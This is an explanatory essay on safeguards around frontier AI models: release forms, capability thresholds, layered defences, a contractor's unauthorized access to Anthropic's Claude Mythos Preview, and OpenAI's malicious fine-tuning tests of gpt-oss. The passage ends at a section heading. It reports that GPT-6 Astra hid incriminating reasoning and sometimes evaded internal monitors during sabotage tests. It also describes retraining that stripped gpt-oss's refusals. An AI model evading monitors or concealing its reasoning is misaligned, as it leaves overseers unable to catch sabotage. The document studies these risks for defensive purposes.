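# Safeguards around frontier AI: vendor security, outside audits, legal accountability and misuse monitoring

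## Release decisions and the safeguards around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer is the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The release decision is the developer's choice of whether to make the model available and, if so, when, to whom and in what form. Public argument about dangerous models mostly concerns this decision, which is understandable because an identifiable company makes it on a specific date and has the obvious alternative of waiting.

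But whether a model does harm depends only partly on its release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can cause harm even if no outside customer uses it, because someone may steal it or it may do damage during the developer's own tests. A model on general sale may do little harm if somebody catches the people misusing it. The outcome also depends on five other safeguards: the security of the developer and its suppliers, audits by outsiders, legal accountability, monitoring for misuse, and human oversight.

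### Forms of release

The most closed option is internal use only, where developers use their own models, often heavily, to write code and run research. The next is restricted release, in which the developer gives the model only to approved organisations or verified users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Under general access, anyone with an account can send requests to the model, but the model stays on the developer's servers. Researchers call controlled interfaces of this kind structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises their appeal as allowing the developer to enforce its rules, monitor use and withdraw access.

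When a developer releases a model with open weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has a copy can run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise calls the choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy, and separates models whose weights anyone can download from fully open ones, where the developer also publishes the source code and training data. A developer can release one model in two forms at once, offering most abilities to all customers and the riskiest ones only to a vetted few.

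### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In an early case of restricted release, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issues.

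OpenAI then released the model in stages, publishing larger and larger versions and leaving time after each to look for bad effects. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the bigger ones with selected partners in AI and security research. After nine months it published the full weights. By then, a Cornell University survey had found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last increase in size seemed to make little difference. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse in practice. It had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but judged this too weak to rely on alone.

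It is hard to say whether the caution helped, because an absence of misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI improvised its release procedure for GPT-2. Developers now write down in advance which levels of ability, called capability thresholds, call for extra precautions. They check whether a model has crossed a threshold by running evaluations, or tests of what the model can do or tends to do.

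OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Safeguards for a Critical model must be in place during development, regardless of whether OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee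 makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is tied more closely to release. Google tests a new frontier model against its "critical capability levels" before the first external deployment, though it may make an exception for low-risk cases, such as giving access to a few trusted testers. For misuse risks, Google requires protections on the model's behaviour only for external deployment, and asks for adequate security around the weights for internal use and further development.

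Anthropic has loosened the link between capability thresholds and release. In its first policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to the latter unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. OpenAI similarly allows itself to lower its requirements after a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces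 the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

This argument is strong, but it also means that the thresholds constrain developers least when competition is most intense, which is probably when one would most want them to apply. Some developers have also not said that they would stop under any conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies by the evaluation group METR, found conditions for halting development in eight of them.

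A capability threshold changed the timing and form of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra but did not prevent it. The company had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unfinished, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it required stricter monitoring and isolation, as set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged its new safeguards good enough. It released the model two days later, at first reserving the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. By the end of September, OpenAI was proposing a rule that would put the important decision well before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier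 AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

### The five other safeguards

Security works before harm happens, by keeping unauthorized people out of a developer's systems and, increasingly, by keeping models in. The developer's staff handle most of it. Some falls to vendors, the outside companies that supply testing, data work or hosting, because an attacker could reach a model through a vendor that has access to it. For models at its High threshold, OpenAI lists strict limits on who can reach the model, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and continuous vetting of suppliers. Good security can stop a thief from copying the weights or a model from getting out of its sandbox (a computing environment meant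 to be sealed off from other systems), but it doesn't stop a customer with a valid account from misusing the model.

**Outside audits** also happen mostly before harm occurs, though an incident can prompt one. In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and practices. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing only the model leaves out the company's security and decision-making. Auditors usually have no power to block anything, so an audit prevents harm only if the developer fixes the problems it found, or if customers, insurers or regulators act on the report. For example, developers have fixed problems that government institutes in Britain and the United States found in unreleased models. But a finding can go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems, and developers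 have a good deal of influence over what auditors examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit justifies.

Legal accountability mostly comes after the harm. Legislators write the duties, and regulators, courts and injured people enforce them. A lawsuit cannot undo an attack, but it can make a developer pay, and that prospect gives other developers a reason to take care beforehand. Some legal duties apply earlier, such as publishing a safety framework, and GovAI credits the companies' voluntary frameworks with laying the groundwork for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is unsettled how much care the law demands, so a company cannot be sure which of today's decisions a court will later call negligent. Having an audit on file may help it show that it was careful.

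In **misuse monitoring**, the developer watches how customers use a model so it can find and stop people who are preparing or causing harm. Typically, a classifier (a smaller automated system that labels text or actions as prohibited or allowed) checks requests and replies. The system blocks what it can and passes harder cases to human reviewers, who can ban an account or alert the police. OpenAI's stated aim is to catch misusers before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm", which implies that some harm will get through. Banned users can return under new names, so developers add identity checks. These measures work only when the model runs where the developer can see it, so they do not cover someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine.

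**Human oversight** means people who can see what a model or its user is doing and have the authority to stop it. They may be the developer's staff, or a customer who has to approve an AI agent's next step. Like monitoring, it works during the event. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, for internal training and tests, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November the company had a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On those figures, most of the delay in stopping a model could come from raising and judging the alarm,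 which can take an hour.

### When two checks fail together

Each of these safeguards sometimes fails, so developers combine several, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies it throughout a model's life, from sandboxes during research to misuse protections after release. To limit cyber misuse of Astra, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers around it, and later analyses past use. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, so refusals alone still missed 8.5%.

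Round numbers make the effect of stacking easier to see. Suppose that refusals miss 10% of attacks and that a classifier also misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(refusal misses) × P(classifier misses, given that refusal missed).

If the two checks are independent, an attack that gets past the refusals is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier. The second factor is then 10%, and the product is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, or 10 successful attacks out of 1,000.

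Now suppose that both checks depend on the same supplier, say for their list of known attack methods. An attack missing from the list gets past both. The second check then adds almost no protection, because it misses close to 100% of the attacks that the first check missed. The share of all attacks that get past both rises towards 10%, or 100 in 1,000.

Even partial dependence between the checks lets more attacks through. If the shared supplier accounts for half of each check's misses and the rest are independent, about 5.3% of attacks get through. If it accounts for only a tenth, 1.8% get through, nearly double the rate for fully independent checks.

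Some shared weaknesses are easy to design against. OpenAI says it has built its research networks so that breaking into one service does not by itself open a path to the internet. A harder one is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on the model to write down what it is doing, so a model that misbehaves and hides it gets past two layers of safeguards at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

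Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is a good reason to ban the account as well as block the message.

### Five questions for each case

The eight cases that follow, from 2025 and 2026, differ a great deal, and some of them involve a near miss or a gap in the rules more than an injury. The same questions apply to all of them:

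1. What was supposed to prevent the harm?
2. What failed?
3. Who noticed, and how long did it take?
4. Who had the power to act?
5. Would a different release decision have changed the outcome?

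## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release reached through a contractor

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On the same day, a handful of people in a private chat group got in through one of Anthropic's vendors and started using the model without permission. The public heard about it two weeks later.

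### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic gave its reasons for restricting the release in *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

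The Linux case is more worrying than a list of bugs because the model also worked out the attack. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to look for serious flaws overnight and woke up to complete, working exploits. A tool like that makes experts faster, but it also lets novices, who greatly outnumber experts, do things they couldn't do before.

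Anthropic expected models with this ability to spread before long, possibly to people less interested in using them safely, but it could influence who had them first. If the maintainers of important software searched their code and fixed its flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, attackers would find fewer flaws to exploit. Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

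Anthropic also lacked the safeguards for a wider release. It wanted classifiers that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model. It had no plans to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, though it hoped to release models of the same class eventually. By October 2026 it had turned invitation-only access into a standing system with three tiers, which security professionals can apply to join. It was moving the Glasswing members into one of those tiers.

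Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling commercially. The closest precedent is probably GPT-2, but in 2019 OpenAI was mostly worried about what people might do with the model, whereas Anthropic could point to many confirmed bugs.

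### Objections to the decision

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". The criticism has some merit, because a company that describes its product as too dangerous to sell is also describing it as very powerful. Tom's Hardware noted that some older models can find many of the same bugs, though not as quickly and possibly not as well. But Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, which is hard to attribute to marketing. OpenAI also released a restricted cybersecurity model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos.

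Other critics accepted the danger but objected to how Anthropic chose who got access. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) complained that no outsider had a full list of the recipients. It also pointed out that the list left out CISA, the US agency that protects critical computer infrastructure, even though the programme had the same purpose. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre did have the model, and that the Treasury was asking for it. Later, according to the office of Rep. Liccardo, a member of the US Congress, the Trump administration grew concerned that Anthropic had given access to a South Korean telecommunications company.

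I think this second group of critics had the better point, or at least the more lasting one. Restricted release lets a private company decide which banks, agencies and foreign firms get a head start. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem, since it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be better placed to do such work.

Anthropic's recent security lapses gave people another reason to doubt that it could restrict the model to the users it had chosen. The public first learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database. In the weeks before the break-in became public, the company had also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

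### How the group got in

Bloomberg first reported the unauthorized access on 21 April, in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). It relied on one anonymous person, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The longer extracts in Slashdot's post of the same title indicate that this person's job had made the access possible.

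The person had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, which gave them permission to use some of those models and the software for testing them. They also belonged to a private group on Discord, a chat service, that hunts for unreleased AI models. Members run bots that search public websites for details that developers have carelessly left there. To reach Mythos, the group still needed to know where Anthropic was hosting it, so they made an educated guess based on the format Anthropic had used for other models.

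They knew the format partly because hackers had earlier breached Mercor, a startup that several leading AI developers use to recruit people for model training work. The leaked material included details of Anthropic's conventions. The Discord group used those details, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it carried out the breach.

Bloomberg's account gives the contractor's existing permission at least as much weight as the lucky guess at a web address. Many headlines mentioned only the guess, which made it sound as if Mythos had no access controls at all. But the contractor's permission should not have been enough to reach Mythos. A contractor whom Anthropic has cleared to test one model should be refused access to another, even if they guess its address. The address's secrecy was used in place of a proper access control, and a breach at one supplier was enough to compromise it. This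 is a variant of the shared-supplier problem, since a leak at Mercor weakened a barrier at a vendor that may have had nothing to do with Mercor.

The source, who had an obvious interest in making the group look harmless, said its members used Mythos regularly from 7 April on for tasks such as building simple websites, and ran no prompts related to cybersecurity. The source said they wanted to play with new models and also chose dull tasks to try to avoid detection by Anthropic. If the second motive is true, fear of monitoring restrained them somewhat, but monitoring for dangerous requests was poorly suited to noticing them, because an intruder's request for a simple website looks like anyone else's. The source also said the group could reach a number of other unreleased Anthropic models.

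Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the vendor. Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the access seemed to run through an external development platform, not the system that serves ordinary customers.

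### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic gave a fuller account four months later, in the Risk Report it published on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April. The company found that a handful of workers at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that lets a program send requests to a model. They had used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web does not connect this with Bloomberg's story, but the month, the model, the contractors and the length of the exposure all fit, so it is very probably the same incident.

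The unauthorized route had been open for several weeks, and it gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. During that time the model ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the weights, reached customer data or broke into the core networks.

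Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but it took up less than half a percent of the two weeks that the model was exposed. Nearly all of the delay came before an outsider noticed the exposure. An alarm on the second day would have prevented most of it, whereas halving the response time would have made almost no difference.

The same report described a larger failure in the same part of the company. Anthropic pays people, through vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages. The vendors were responsible for vetting these people, and many vendors could not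 have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic conceded that somebody planning harm could probably have got a job at one of them.

Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message that people had sent in the period for dangerous biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about biology, but the search would not have detected someone using the model without authorization to build websites.

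Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undetected. That seems right, since a developer can secure the systems it considers dangerous and still overlook weak security in a department it never assessed.

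### Using a model and stealing its weights

The Discord group was able to use Mythos but did not obtain the model itself. People often conflate these two kinds of loss, which differ in how long they last and which security measures prevent them.

Someone who uses a model without permission still depends on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut the person off, as Anthropic did. Cancelling the key ends the access, but the person may already have caused harm and can keep any exploits the model has written.

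A developer can't control what someone does with copied weights, just as it can't control what someone does with a downloaded open-weight model. The thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals and can pass the file on. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* raises the concern that criminals might steal weights that are then published or otherwise spread widely. A restricted release would then become an open one without anyone having decided to open it.

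A developer mainly needs tight control over accounts to prevent unauthorised use. It can tie each credential to particular models and tasks, make keys expire quickly, check the people its vendors hire, and look for use that doesn't match a person's job, even when the requests are harmless. For example, a contractor hired to grade answers should trigger an alert by building websites with an unannounced model.

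Protecting weights depends more on controlling machines and networks. The developer keeps few copies, lets few people near them and limits how much data can leave. Limiting outgoing data works because weights are big. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. At a megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, which gives somebody a chance to notice. The limit would not have stopped the Discord group, because a chatbot's answers are small enough to fit within it.

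### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of weights dates from 2024, when Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They defined five levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever happens to be vulnerable.
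- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers, such as large intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker because nobody can be confident of keeping out a sufficiently determined state with years to try. SL5 also takes years to prepare because it affects building design and hardware purchases, so a developer that expects to need it in 2029 must start well before then.

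Developers are well below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, meaning their defences should disrupt criminals and insiders but not nation-states. The companies' own documents give security targets more often than ratings. In 2025 Google's safety framework recommended security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model could do. Anthropic's current policy requires protection against insiders. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the standard.

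Anthropic has done some work towards the higher levels. In an update on its security goals, it described prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, including what working with an air gap (no connection to outside networks) would require. It mostly wanted to learn how much this would reduce productivity. It planned to start running models for users in isolated environments soon, but postponed the matching physical security in favour of other work. These goals come from a published roadmap, and Anthropic describes such goals as public goals that it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments".

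RAND's security levels concern theft of model weights, and nobody stole any in April. An SL3 rating is therefore compatible with what happened, even though SL3 should handle insider threats and an insider got through. A developer could in principle reach SL5 and still let a contractor send requests to a restricted model. A company's RAND level is a poor guide to whether it can keep a restricted release restricted, though I suspect many readers of safety frameworks assume otherwise.

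### The hardening that began in April

Anthropic was already tightening its security when the story broke. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said that its security team had begun a company-wide effort in early April that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It gave several reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, Anthropic's staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older methods of access control and monitoring could not handle, and the company was adding infrastructure faster than it could secure it.

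Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays on even when it isn't needed, so an attacker who steals such an account can use it at any time. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic without an explicit exception, which makes it harder for a thief to get weights out and for a misbehaving model to reach the internet. Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder in one service to move to the next. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure, tightened the isolated environments in which its software runs, and installed more monitoring on individual machines.

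Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and rotated some researchers off model training. Its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

These are sensible measures, and a company that pauses product development to fix its security is making a real sacrifice. But Anthropic's list mainly covers its own machines, so it mainly addresses theft and models getting out. The April intruders came through a vendor, and nothing on the list deals specifically with what a vendor's staff can access. Anthropic later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which caused a different kind of trouble that summer.

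### Does the breach show that restricted release is futile?

Some people concluded from the episode that the approach was hopeless. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail".

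Lindner's point about numbers works like an attacker's repeated attempts, because each person with access adds another chance of a leak. Suppose each person has an independent 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 100 people, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The 0.1% is invented, but the pattern holds for other small rates. A developer that shares a model with several thousand people should plan for a leak even if it has chosen them carefully.

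Despite the breach, the restriction still limited who could use Mythos. General access would have given the model to the Discord group on the first day, along with any criminal who could pay for it. As far as anyone has shown, the group used its access to make websites. Adding some hobbyists to a few dozen approved organisations is a much smaller change than opening the model to everyone. The Next Web similarly wrote at the time that the breach undermined the logic of the restricted rollout "without entirely defeating it".

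The leak also didn't reduce the time Anthropic wanted to give defenders to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, since the outsiders spent their two weeks with the model on web design. The Next Web later put the number of critical flaws Project Glasswing found in a month at 10,000. OpenAI's progress probably did more to shorten the defenders' head start than the leak did.

Later evidence gives the reply some further support. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described malicious cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them used its more widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Mythos. I give this moderate weight. Far fewer people could use Mythos, so I would expect fewer cases, although limiting the number of users is the purpose of a restriction. More seriously, Anthropic had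 missed the Discord group until somebody told it, so its failure to find misuse is weaker evidence that there was none.

The critics' best argument is that others might have got in the same way. The number of people with access is a poor guide to harm, because a single competent spy agency could do more damage with Mythos than a million ordinary customers. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have had access if a random Discord forum did is too hasty, because the forum had a member with a contractor's credentials. But an intelligence agency could recruit or plant such a person, and Anthropic has admitted that getting hired at a vendor would probably have been possible. No public evidence shows that any state did this, though a state would presumably have been more discreet than the forum group, which gave a demonstration to a reporter.

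Even well-meaning intruders carry some risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that unauthorised users could inadvertently cause serious harm by giving a very capable model a hard goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. Building a simple website is far from that scenario, but the hobbyists chose their own tasks and Anthropic had no say in them.

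Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026), a post on a technology blog, argued that either Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed and the breach was a colossal failure, or the breach was no big deal and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a breach can turn out to be minor even when the model is dangerous, because the model's danger depends on what a capable attacker could do with it, and the severity of the breach depends on who got in. If a laboratory loses track of a virus sample and a teenager returns it unopened, the virus is no less deadly. The blog is right, though, that losing control of something that dangerous is a serious failure.

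A stricter release decision probably would not have kept the group out either. Lindner blamed the number of organizations given access, but the intruders came through a vendor that helped Anthropic evaluate its models or label its data, not through Apple, Microsoft or any other publicly named Glasswing partner. Developers need that work done whether or not they release anything. The route was open before the announcement, and the group said it could reach other models that Anthropic had not released to anyone. If Anthropic had cancelled Project Glasswing on 6 April and kept Mythos to itself, the same contractor might well have found it.

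## gpt-oss: a release that cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic could shut the intruders out of Mythos Preview because it could cancel the key they were using. OpenAI gave up that option with gpt-oss. On 5 August 2025 it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. The larger model is a file of about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics chip, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models for harm after release, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Its ability to prevent misuse therefore depended almost entirely on what it learned before the release.

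### Retraining the model as an attacker would

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will modify. The team, who worked at OpenAI, decided to make such modifications themselves, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning (fine-tuning is extra training on top of a finished model).

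OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could substantially change an existing one.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its capabilities about the same. On a set of long questions about making biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the published model would not have measured its ability to answer these questions.

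The team then tried to make the model more skilled in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had planted errors. The model fell furthest short of human experts at finding such errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a practice system to find hidden text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

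They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below its High threshold, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better would presumably be below it too. An attacker could already download the Chinese models, so comparing gpt-oss with them gives its marginal risk, meaning the danger that its release adds to what is already available.

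In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest open model, but usually by a small margin.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code on their own machine, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

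OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was not High in either area, and the company released the weights.

For its time, this was a good test. OpenAI used its own training methods, which were better than those most attackers would have. It also didn't modify the Chinese models, so it probably understated how dangerous an attacker could make them and overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. But the cybersecurity training data contained no real zero-day flaws, and the team gave the model fairly simple tools.

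The more serious problem is the use of marginal risk as a standard. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the testing and made gpt-oss look less novel, although its capabilities had not changed. If every developer only has to show that its model is no more than slightly better than the best open one, ten successive releases that each add three points on a test of dangerous skills will add thirty in total, without any single release looking alarming. Wallace and colleagues gave much the same warning and said that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

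### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them a draft of the paper, non-public details of the training data and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

Some of these changes made the test harder to pass by accident. OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols and built a new test from experts' own laboratory protocols, which were not online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also replaced an outdated virology test, separated the questions a model refused from those it couldn't answer, and stated its assumptions about an attacker's resources more clearly.

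OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had done this in some evaluations and expected little gain from doing it in the rest. The second was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, from its risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it had no other test that measured quite the same thing. The third was to estimate what an attacker could do by using a closed model for most questions and an open one for those the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, so the estimate would reveal little.

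METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, whereas METR's tally comes to eight, apparently because they disagreed about METR's request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share them, so METR could judge whether the tests were hard enough but did not know what results would count as High.

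OpenAI had also kept the review narrow. It would consider only testing suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if somebody better funded than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the result. That seems a fairly natural worry with an open-weight model, since the start-up need not mean any harm. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request, a comparison with an unpublished draft, and said its conclusions had not changed.

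### Which safeguards survive publication

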